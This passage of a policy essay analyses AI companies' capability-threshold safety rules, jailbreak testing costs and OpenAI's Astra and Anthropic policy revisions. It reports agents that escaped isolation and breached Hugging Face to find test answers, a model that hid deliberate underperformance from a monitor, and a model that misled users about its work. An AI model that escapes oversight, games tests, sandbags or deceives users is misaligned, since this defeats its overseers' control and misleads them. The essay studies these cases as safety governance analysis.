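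An if-then rule is hard to follow when the safeguards take longer to build than the warning period. If a company needs four years to build the safeguards and its tests give one year's warning, it must either start building three years before the warning or pause for three years after the model reaches the threshold. The task force wants companies to do the slow work early, so that by 2028 or 2029 they could reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. A company that follows this advice will spend heavily on protection for a model that may arrive much later than expected.

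Money and time alone may not get a company to SL5. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, goes further and argues that only governments have the powers SL5 requires, including counterintelligence against foreign infiltrators. It adds that companies have too little market incentive to pay for protection that mostly benefits the rest of the country. If this is right, a company's ability to keep a promise of SL5 depends partly on the government.

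Even perfect security for the weights would not protect the knowledge of how to train them. A follow-up RAND study found that this knowledge is much harder to contain because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

Painter said that some companies at the frontier have fewer than 30 employees. One person told Painter that meeting the security requirements might mean stopping all research and moving the entire team onto security. Companies writing such rules therefore ask whether the required levels are commercially viable. Large companies can spread the cost over far more revenue, so a uniform requirement would favour them.

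Keeping the rule is even harder if a rival reaches the dangerous capability first. Painter thought it quite likely that companies would then feel pressure to cross their own limits. METR's early proposals contained an escape clause for this case, but a company that used it would have to tell the authorities that the overall risk was intolerable, call for government intervention, and be open with its employees and the public. Painter conceded that nobody had worked out what would count as calling for intervention, but thought the priority was to stop companies from pretending that they still had the risk under control. Anthropic has since made its highest security level a recommendation to the industry.

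### Testing whether safeguards are enough

The usual test of a misuse safeguard is red-teaming. In Karnofsky's version, a dedicated team, perhaps from outside the company, tries to get dangerous help from the model and approves the safeguards only if the team fails. Testers look especially for a universal jailbreak, a bypass that works on most harmful requests. A company can also offer a bounty to anyone who finds one. This attracts people and ideas that a hired team would miss, but an unclaimed bounty is weak evidence that the safeguards work if the bounty is small or few skilled people tried for it.

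By this standard, safeguards have improved a great deal but still fail. AISI got past the safeguards of every system it tested for a December 2025 report. But the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours across successive models, according to Computer Weekly. UKTN (2025) put the improvement at roughly 40-fold. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI's team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

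FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures cost instead of time. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it ran several hundred thousand automatically generated prompts against four models and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. It counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For Grok 4.5, finding one that worked in every domain tested cost $58. Finding a universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

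These costs apply to an unskilled attacker using FAR.AI's tools, which recombine known techniques. For some models, an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. Six hours of an expert's time would normally cost far less than $14,000, so a model could do well on FAR.AI's measure and badly on AISI's. The comparison between models is more informative than the dollar figures because all four faced the same attacks.

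How long a safeguard must withstand red-teaming before release depends on how many people will attack it afterward. Suppose red-teamers find bypasses at a constant rate of r per hour. The chance that they find none in T hours is e^(−rT), which falls to 5 percent when r is about 3/T. If they find none in 300 hours, they can exclude only rates above about one bypass per 100 hours. If 1,000 equally skilled people then spend ten hours each on the released model, they could find as many as 100 bypasses.

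A company can reduce this danger by catching attackers while they are still searching for a bypass, and by fixing it quickly if someone finds one. A test that counts only the hours to the first bypass doesn't measure either defence. Anthropic's first policy accordingly included a maximum time for responding to a jailbreak.

OpenAI says it tests its protections against its models' own actions by having teams of its strongest models try to escape their isolation and reach the internet. It also replayed records of the Hugging Face incident through its new monitoring system. In that replay, Business Today reported, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI already knew what that attack looked like, so a better test came in September 2026, when a model in training reached the internet through a configuration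 error. The system flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. That is fast enough to stop an attack that takes a day, but not one that takes ten minutes.

### Safety cases for training

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines set out what a safety case for frontier reinforcement learning should contain. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment.

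The guidelines call for evidence on how the developer trains the model to behave, isolates it, and monitors it. Developers should repair training tasks that reward cheating and track how often models recognise tests. They should store records of the models' actions where nobody can alter them. If nobody responds in time to a priority alert, the training run should pause automatically.

Other measures are meant to keep the safety case from becoming a formality. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a second staff member writes a dissent looking for holes in the argument, and the training team has to answer it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. The Insider reported that by November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for any research task in which a model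 acts as an agent.

The veto lets one unconvinced reviewer stop the work, so it is stronger than the advisory role OpenAI's framework gives its Safety Advisory Group. But all the reviewers with a veto work for the company. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi would also give a veto to the board and technical staff.

OpenAI acknowledges that these cases are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Aircraft engineers can use decades of failure records for similar parts, while AI developers have few records, and each new model may make the old ones irrelevant. A model, unlike a wing, may also behave differently when it is being tested. AI developers therefore have no sound basis for a numerical limit like the one in aviation.

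thezvi thinks the guidelines would be a huge improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out, but that even then they would not amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. One of thezvi's worries is that they work by enumeration. A developer can answer every danger on its list and still be caught out by one that isn't there. Much of what OpenAI has published is indeed closer to a list of good practices than to an argument that a particular run is safe. It is still useful to write the argument down, because a reviewer can attack a stated assumption. The risk is that people will trust the document as they would trust one for an aircraft.

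### Marginal risk as a standard

A company may also argue that its safeguards are sufficient because its model has little marginal risk, meaning it adds little to existing danger. Painter reports that companies often ask whether tests measure marginal risk or merely show that a model can help with something people could already do using a search engine. The question is reasonable because restricting a model that is no more useful than a textbook would burden its users without protecting anyone.

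The standard is more contentious when it compares a model with other companies' models, though there is a serious argument for doing so. If one model refuses an attacker, the attacker can try another, so as long as Grok 4.5 costs $58 to break, raising the cost of breaking Claude Fable 5 from $14,000 to $50,000 may prevent few attacks. A careful company that holds back could also lose customers and influence to a careless one, leaving the public no safer.

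The objection is that every company can then justify leaving out safeguards by citing another company's model. Suppose two companies offer equally dangerous models without safeguards, and the chance of a successful attack is 5 percent if either model remains unprotected and zero if neither does. Adding safeguards to only one model would not reduce the risk, but adding them to both would eliminate it. Both companies would therefore pass a test of marginal risk, even though their models together cause all of the risk.

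Real models are also imperfect substitutes for one another. Attackers may not know which model is weakest, and each failed attempt takes time and gives someone a chance to notice them. A second unprotected model therefore usually adds some risk, even if less than the first.

A regulator could still compare a company's safeguards with its competitors', but use the best-protected models to set the minimum. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published with its leaderboard, is based on whether a model can withstand attacks that other developers' defences already stop. A company then can't excuse weak safeguards by pointing to a rival with weaker ones. Meeting the minimum shows only that a model resists known attacks, not that it is safe.

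Companies would have less reason to rely on marginal risk if their competitors had to meet the same requirements. OpenAI has proposed common standards partly so that developers who take more precautions do not lose out, according to InfoCom, a Greek news site. OpenAI cited its own decision to pause training, which put it at a competitive disadvantage and which it made without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. The proposal left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

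## What happened when thresholds were reached

Anthropic first used its Level 3 protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI first treated a model as possibly Critical in August 2026, while preparing Astra for release. Both companies acted before showing that their models had crossed the threshold, and both released them once they judged their safeguards good enough. OpenAI's case is harder to interpret because a serious accident had happened a few weeks earlier.

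### Claude Opus 4

The Responsible Scaling Policy then in force required Anthropic to apply its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections to any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, the policy also required these protections for any model that Anthropic had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below that capability threshold.

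Anthropic concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the threshold, but saw some improvement on tasks that stand in for work on biological weapons. It then decided to prepare ASL-3 protections for its next top model, whether or not tests had shown they were needed. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of these tasks, including ones about acquiring viruses. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) also reports that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. The document describes these results in words rather than scores.

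Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, went through the same evaluations. It improved less, and Anthropic released it under the older ASL-2 protections. The results may have affected this decision more than the one about Opus 4, because Anthropic already planned to release Opus 4 with stronger protections.

Anthropic launched Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that the model was over the ASL-3 threshold, though it did rule out the need for the next level, ASL-4. It called the protections precautionary and said it might remove them if further tests showed they were not needed. But by Anthropic's own summary of its policy, any model it could not place well below the threshold had to have ASL-3 protections, so applying them looks more like compliance than a voluntary measure.

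The main new safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers. Making a weapon takes many steps, so Anthropic aimed to stop universal jailbreaks that would help an attacker at every step, and did not try to withhold single facts such as the chemical formula for sarin. The classifiers initially covered only biological weapons, although the threshold covered four kinds of weapon. Before launch, Anthropic paid outside researchers to attack the classifiers. This and other red-teaming revealed a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and the company said it had found remedies for them.

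Anthropic also put in place more than 100 security controls to protect the weights, mainly against capable non-state attackers. Two people had to authorise access to the weights, and the company limited how fast data could leave its secure systems. It called these data limits preliminary and expected to lower them enough to make theft very difficult "over time", so some of the protections were still incomplete when it activated them.

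Anthropic's announcement mentions no delay to the launch of Opus 4. The safeguards took work to build and required some extra computation, and their classifiers would block some legitimate requests by mistake. The lack of a reported delay supports the claim that a known trigger helps a company prepare, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic would have held the model back if the safeguards had been late.

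Outsiders could read a report that matched the misuse safeguards to seven written criteria, such as red-teaming and rapid repair. They could check that Anthropic had addressed each criterion, but they had to trust Anthropic's judgment that the measures were enough. Anthropic also withheld details of the attacks it was most worried about, to avoid encouraging them. It had edited the ASL-3 standard shortly before activating it. According to a critical forum post, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, TIME published an article about the activation before the launch and then temporarily removed it.

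### The Hugging Face incident

During the July 2026 hacking tests that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's models were supposed to have no internet access. They got online anyway, coordinated through an improvised message board, and searched Hugging Face's systems for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, played a smaller part, and Astra was not involved.

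OpenAI could have caught the problem earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant the team's observations were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came three days later, and on 21 July the company announced that its models were responsible.

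### Astra

OpenAI classes a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can break into many well-defended systems unaided or carry out new kinds of attack. OpenAI must then halt the model's development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Under this rule, OpenAI can specify the safeguards after a model reaches the threshold, whereas Anthropic already had written criteria for its safeguards when it activated ASL-3.

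On the night of 6 August 2026, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It published the finding the next day, and on 1 September it announced that Astra did meet the threshold. The table gives some of the results behind that decision, as reported by OpenAI. Irregular, an outside security lab, ran the last two tests.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
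|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox Bench | Break software of the kinds used in OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without their source code, with four attempts at each | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Complete a long attack at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

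Astra also scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which asks models to exploit known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. OpenAI suspected that Astra's memory of published flaws had inflated this score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw that it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol on this version, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

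In the tests closest to the threshold, Astra attacked widely used, well-defended software in a laboratory. Experts watched for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. In a separate test, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control of an operating system in less than 12 hours.

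These results are impressive, but one browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges. OpenAI could have argued that the wording supported a High rating, but it chose the stricter Critical rating. This counts against the suspicion that a company will always settle doubtful cases in its own favour.

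During development, OpenAI isolated Astra's test environments, strengthened the protection of its weights, and monitored it whenever it used tools. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter controls, but let other work continue. It also required Astra models to pass new alignment tests before staff could use the models widely.

For the release, OpenAI had trained Astra to resist jailbreaks. Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in one set of adversarial hacking requests, while Sol refused 59 percent. Four outside firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks, which the company said it had addressed.

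OpenAI also restricted Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to vetted users. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4 percent of a set of requests to write code showing that a flaw could be exploited, compared with 92 percent under Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders. Fortune's *OpenAI to limit release of its Astra model* (2026) reports that the first testers with full access included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. The restriction therefore made a large practical difference, but it depends on OpenAI vetting people well and on those people protecting their accounts.

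Monitoring was probably the weakest safeguard. OpenAI added a system that reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task, but because it runs alongside the model, it may step in only after harm has occurred. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. In one experiment, OpenAI told both models to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read only their reasoning caught Sol almost every time, but caught Astra on fewer than 11 percent of the questions it had deliberately failed. Monitors that could also see the model's actions did much better in tests of sabotage. OpenAI still concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert underperformance.

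OpenAI had instructed Astra to cheat, so the experiment does not show that Astra cheats on its own. But the experiment matters for two ratings in the same system card. OpenAI rated Astra below High for AI self-improvement and below Critical for biology, and both ratings depend on the model having performed as well as it could.

Astra came out on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. The length of the delay is uncertain because OpenAI had not announced a release date, though Fortune put it at a few weeks.

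Outsiders could see more than in Anthropic's case. OpenAI published its first finding within a day, and later the test scores and some results from outside evaluators. However, its leadership used an internal report to decide that the safeguards were sufficient, and the public got only a summary. OpenAI withheld the rest partly because it might help attackers. It also withheld the names of the browser and operating system that Astra had broken into. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay.

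### What the rule caused

On 18 August, OpenAI reported that it had paused some training for two weeks and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company's separate statements indicate roughly how much of this was due to the deployment rule. Readers could easily credit the rule with all of it, because OpenAI announced the pauses alongside its finding about Astra.

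| Measure | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Immediate pause on research runs in which models could run code or use tools that reached the internet | Hugging Face incident |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Hugging Face incident |
| Strictest security for all work on Astra, with other Astra work paused | Finding of 7 August |
| Monitoring of Astra whenever it used tools, beyond training and tests | Finding of 7 August |
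| Hold on the largest training run, until 28 August | Both |
| Limits on access to Astra's hacking abilities | Finding that Astra was Critical |

The two-week pause got the most attention but provides the least evidence about the rule's effect. OpenAI said it paused this training after the incident to make its training systems more secure. It would probably have done so even without a Preparedness Framework. The cause of the hold on the largest run is harder to determine, because OpenAI described its slowdown as a response to the incident, Astra's abilities, and rapid progress in its research.

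The rule's clearest effects are narrower. OpenAI says that the extra monitoring of Astra began with its finding on 7 August, and that it requires the strictest security because Astra may be Critical. The incident probably influenced these measures too, because OpenAI had just learned from it which of its controls could fail. In June, OpenAI might have written much weaker requirements for a Critical model.

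### Later halts and ratings

In September, OpenAI again halted training on its most powerful models after an agent found a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Like the July halt, this was a response to something a model had done, so it isn't evidence that capability thresholds work. It does suggest that OpenAI had become quicker to stop work.

OpenAI then held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*, the model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and handled complex jobs on its own. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it sometimes misled users about what it had done. It also sometimes continued without checking with the user, and used outside tools when this could be risky.

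OpenAI gave up more here than when it delayed GPT-6 Astra, because it cancelled the launch. According to Jain, the reason was the model's behavior rather than a new dangerous ability. OpenAI judged that a finished model was not good enough, which is closer to case-by-case approval than to an if-then commitment. The decision shows that discretion can produce a stricter result than a capability threshold. It also shows a gap in rules that cover only capabilities, since a model can become less trustworthy without becoming more capable of severe harm.

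In September, GPT-6 Astra solved 78 percent of a set of real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments but was below OpenAI's High level for AI self-improvement. In November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High and released it, as that rating permits. This change within about ten weeks shows how little time a company may have between one threshold and the next.

### Did the rules work?

There is a good case that the thresholds affected what the companies did. Both companies acted without waiting for proof of danger, adding protections that made their models less convenient for legitimate users. OpenAI also slowed work on an important product and publicly gave it the worst rating in its framework. Axios wrote that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on one of its own models because of the model's hacking abilities. Without a threshold, OpenAI could have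 presented the same test results simply as an improvement.

Sceptics can object that each company judged its own model and set its own standard for the safeguards. OpenAI released a Critical model within a month, under a framework it had rewritten in 2025 and already planned to change again. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some releases but neither was stopping. Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's.

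OpenAI met its requirements for a Critical model in four weeks, so those requirements do not include protection against the most capable states, which Thiergart and colleagues describe as taking years to build. The speed of the release is not damning in itself, because OpenAI did not start from nothing in August. It had been strengthening its hacking safeguards since February, when it first released a model rated High in cybersecurity.

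The rules seem to have affected when the companies released these models and what protections they added, which supports a limited version of the favourable view. Neither case shows that a rule would delay a release for long. Anthropic had its safeguards ready by launch day, and OpenAI judged its own sufficient after a few weeks. The rules would face a harder test if a company had a finished model, a competitor about to launch, and safeguards that would not be ready for a year.

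Two cases also cannot show how often such rules work, because the public hears about a rule mainly when a company acts on it. If ten models had crossed a threshold and their developers had noticed or admitted only two, the public record would look the same as if only two had crossed and the rules had worked both times. A company whose tests failed to detect that its model had crossed the threshold would publish an ordinary system card with a reassuring result.

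The Hugging Face incident may have involved a failure of this kind. One of OpenAI's conditions for Critical is that a model can carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. In July, agents that had been given a narrow test task found unknown flaws and broke into Hugging Face's live systems without any person directing them. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, and it calls Astra the first model it has designated Critical. The research model behind most of the attack may have been below the threshold, because many agents pooled their work, they used some login details that were already exposed online, and Hugging Face may not count as a well-defended target. But if that model did meet the condition, it did so weeks before OpenAI applied the rule to Astra.

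Outsiders can examine this question only because the agents attacked a company that noticed. If they had stayed inside OpenAI's network, the warning signs from May might never have become public. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July. The public still depends mainly on OpenAI's own account of what happened in May and June.

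## Whether a company can bind itself

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote the rules they followed in these cases, and either company could have changed them. A company can escape its own rule by breaking it, using an exception written into it, or rewriting it, and will normally choose whichever option does the company the least harm. How strongly the rule binds the company therefore depends on how much harm that option would do.

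A company usually loses least by rewriting the rule. Suppose it would lose 16 from a delay, 20 in trust, staff and customers from an open breach, 12 from using an exception, and 5 from rewriting the rule. These figures are illustrative and leave out harm from the release itself, which is the same for all three ways to avoid the delay. The company will rewrite the rule, so raising the penalty for a breach from 20 to 200 would make no difference. The earlier condition for keeping a rule, which weighs the loss from delay against harm and the expected penalty, applies only while the company leaves the rule unchanged.

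Rewriting a rule harms a company less than breaking it, partly because the company can present the new version as an improvement, and it may well be one. Outsiders then have to judge whether the new text is better, which is harder than judging whether the company broke a promise.

### Anthropic's nine versions

The table lists the changes that did most to alter what Anthropic had to do.

| Version | Date | Change |
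|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Pause if safeguards fall behind; exception for an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Exception extended to competitors without equivalent safeguards; fixed sixfold buffer dropped |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Promise to define the next level's tests in advance dropped |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Sophisticated insiders excluded from the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Implied pause dropped; some safeguards become recommendations to the industry; Risk Reports and a public roadmap added |
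| 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | AI research threshold redefined twice; other edits |

Version 3.4 was apparently still in force in mid-November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found no entry on Anthropic's policy page later than the August risk report.

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment, under which the safety levels "implicitly" required a temporary pause in training if safety work fell behind. According to GovAI, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if "a clearly bad actor" was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From 2024, ordinary competition could be enough, because Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It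 promised in that case to press the US government for regulation.

The 2024 version also loosened two requirements that Anthropic had just failed to meet. It extended the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six, and replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates of how models would improve. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had forced teams to test often instead of improving their methods, and that nobody could yet calculate a precise buffer. Both explanations are plausible, but a company that relaxes each rule it has trouble keeping will appear fully compliant even if its rules do little to constrain it.

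Anthropic made two more edits shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4. In March 2025, it dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. On 14 May, eight days before it activated its ASL-3 protections, it narrowed the security standard that those protections had to meet. The standard already didn't require protection against insiders working for the most sophisticated states. After the edit, it also didn't require protection against any other sophisticated insiders or anyone a state had compromised. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft, and that few employees could steal the model anyway. This may be correct, but outsiders couldn't tell whether Anthropic had narrowed the standard for this reason or because it was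 about to miss it.

Version 3.0 was the largest change. GovAI noted that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and weakened only its promises about future ones. For example, protection against theft by state hackers became a recommendation for the whole industry. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match them. It now starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

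### The AI research threshold

Until February 2026, the policy's next threshold for AI research was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from a model with goals of its own and explaining how the company had reduced them.

On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. But it added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

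On 24 February, Anthropic replaced the threshold with one that a model would reach if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. According to GovAI, Anthropic had previously used this definition for the next threshold up. Anthropic also turned the duty to write an affirmative case into a recommendation to the industry. Karnofsky had been pushing for a new policy for about a year, so the finding of 10 February did not start the process. But Anthropic raised the threshold just as it was finding it hard to show that its models were below the old one.

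Anthropic then revised the definition twice. In April, it specified that AI progress itself had to double, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. In July, it excluded cases in which progress was steady or slowing but would have been far slower without AI, because the threshold was meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement. The company admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

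The July revision took effect on 8 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July were already over the threshold, though it agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's August report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unpublished version, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold. With a margin this small, the threshold's wording could easily decide whether the models count as having crossed it.

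Anthropic made its next statements in documents for investors, as it prepared to sell shares to the public. In its filing of 26 October, it stated that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. On 2 November, it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it announced that it had done so. It based this announcement on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A system card dated 9 November stated that Anthropic's newest released model had not met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's website.

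Karnofsky wrote in February that the old policy would have required a pause or slowdown at this level. Under version 3.4, Anthropic instead plans to pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and have AI check the logs, assess its models' alignment, and publish its findings. The definition changed in the meantime, so the comparison is inexact, but Anthropic appears to have removed the pause less than nine months before it would have applied.

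### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's trial framework of December 2023 scored each model's risk before and after safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if its score after safeguards was Medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was High or lower. A model that scored Critical before safeguards therefore needed safeguards that lowered its score by at least one level for further development and at least two levels for release.

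Under the 2025 version, OpenAI rates what the model can do regardless of safeguards, so Astra was still rated Critical when it went on sale. To release it, OpenAI only had to judge that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. Under the 2023 wording, OpenAI would have had to state that the risk remaining after safeguards was no more than Medium.

It is hard to say how much stricter that would have been, because OpenAI would have made the judgment in both cases. A company very confident in its safeguards could pass either test. The older wording committed OpenAI to a named level of remaining risk, which critics could compare with its published definition. "Sufficiently" gives them less to check against. But the 2025 wording prevents a company from making a dangerous model look ordinary by scoring its safeguards generously.

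In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company thought the document, most of which dated from 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company was also adding safeguards earlier in development and making them tougher during later training.

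These changes make the rules stricter, so companies do not always rewrite their rules to escape them. OpenAI also rated Astra Critical under the existing framework without waiting for the new text. It does not appear to have published a replacement framework. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether the next Critical model will face a harder test than Astra did.

### The competition argument

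Anthropic's main reason for dropping the implied pause was competition. It argues that the total risk from AI depends on every frontier developer. If one pauses to build safeguards while the others carry on without them, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier and its influence over policy. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused. PC Gamer reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

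Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on how much risk it removes from the company's own models and how much it adds through its rivals' models. Suppose a careful company's models add 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe and its rivals' models add 6. A pause removes the 2, but the rivals' share may rise because they gain customers and staff and lose the benefit of the careful company's research. If their share rises to 7, the total falls from 8 to 7, but if it rises to 9, the total increases to 9.

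The second effect should grow with the length of the pause. A company that stopped for three years to build protection against the most capable states would probably lose its place at the frontier, while one that stopped for a few weeks would probably keep it. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August 2026 and released the model in early September. By 19 September, Anthropic was considering a new release to counter OpenAI's momentum, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). This is one case, and OpenAI had a very strong model to sell, but it suggests that competition is a much better excuse for refusing an open-ended pause than a short one. Anthropic conceded in version 3.0, and still does in 3.4, that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

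The arithmetic also leaves out what a pause might persuade others to do. GovAI thinks that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and could have prompted governments to act. Karnofsky expects that, in the current political climate, a pause would instead make the company look alarmist and make it easier for its competitors to raise money. Persuading others would also be hard in the "zone of ambiguity" that Anthropic described in biology, where its tests can show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high. A company that paused at that point would be asking others to stop because of a danger it could not demonstrate.

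### When declaring a threshold is expensive

Karnofsky's other argument is that a company has an incentive to avoid declaring a threshold reached when that would halt development. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls, but reported feeling enormous pressure to find that its models lacked the relevant abilities and that its safeguards were on track. A stricter consequence can therefore make a rule less likely to take effect.

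The events of November 2026 fit this argument. Anthropic declared, based on a forecast, that it had met its AI research threshold. It could have waited for clearer evidence, and the declaration did not oblige it to stop. But other pressures might have led it to make the same declaration under the old policy. METR had spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and published its findings on 5 November. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, promised the same day to report on where the company stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic was also about to sell shares to investors who would want to know.

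Anthropic hopes that public goals can provide some of the motivation that the threat of a pause used to provide. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals it calls "ambitious, yet achievable", and the company grades its own progress. In April 2026, it reported meeting two of them by launching some unconventional security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. A company can meet goals like these without giving up a launch. They are useful for getting work done, but they do little to delay a model's release if the work is late.

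Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI at first opposed version 3.0 but came to view it more favourably. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the commitment and actually pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the commitment but use its exception when the time came, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the commitment openly and publish more about its risks. They preferred the third option because they had never thought a pause likely and considered honesty better than a promise the company would not keep. But they also thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worried that other companies would weaken their commitments without publishing more in return.

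The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also credits Anthropic with admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises, but objects that people had already relied on them. Someone who joined the company or defended it because of the pause commitment cannot take that decision back. In thezvi's view, breaking such promises makes it harder for anyone to trust Anthropic later and for AI companies and governments to coordinate. The second part of the piece describes the new policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since Anthropic can change it at any time.

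This objection weakens the competition argument even if no company can safely stop alone. Several would then need to stop together, and each will do so only if it believes the others' promises. A company that drops a promise because its rivals might not cooperate gives them a reason to doubt its next one. But if GovAI is right that Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway, Anthropic's rivals already had reason to doubt its old promise.

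### Making rules harder to loosen

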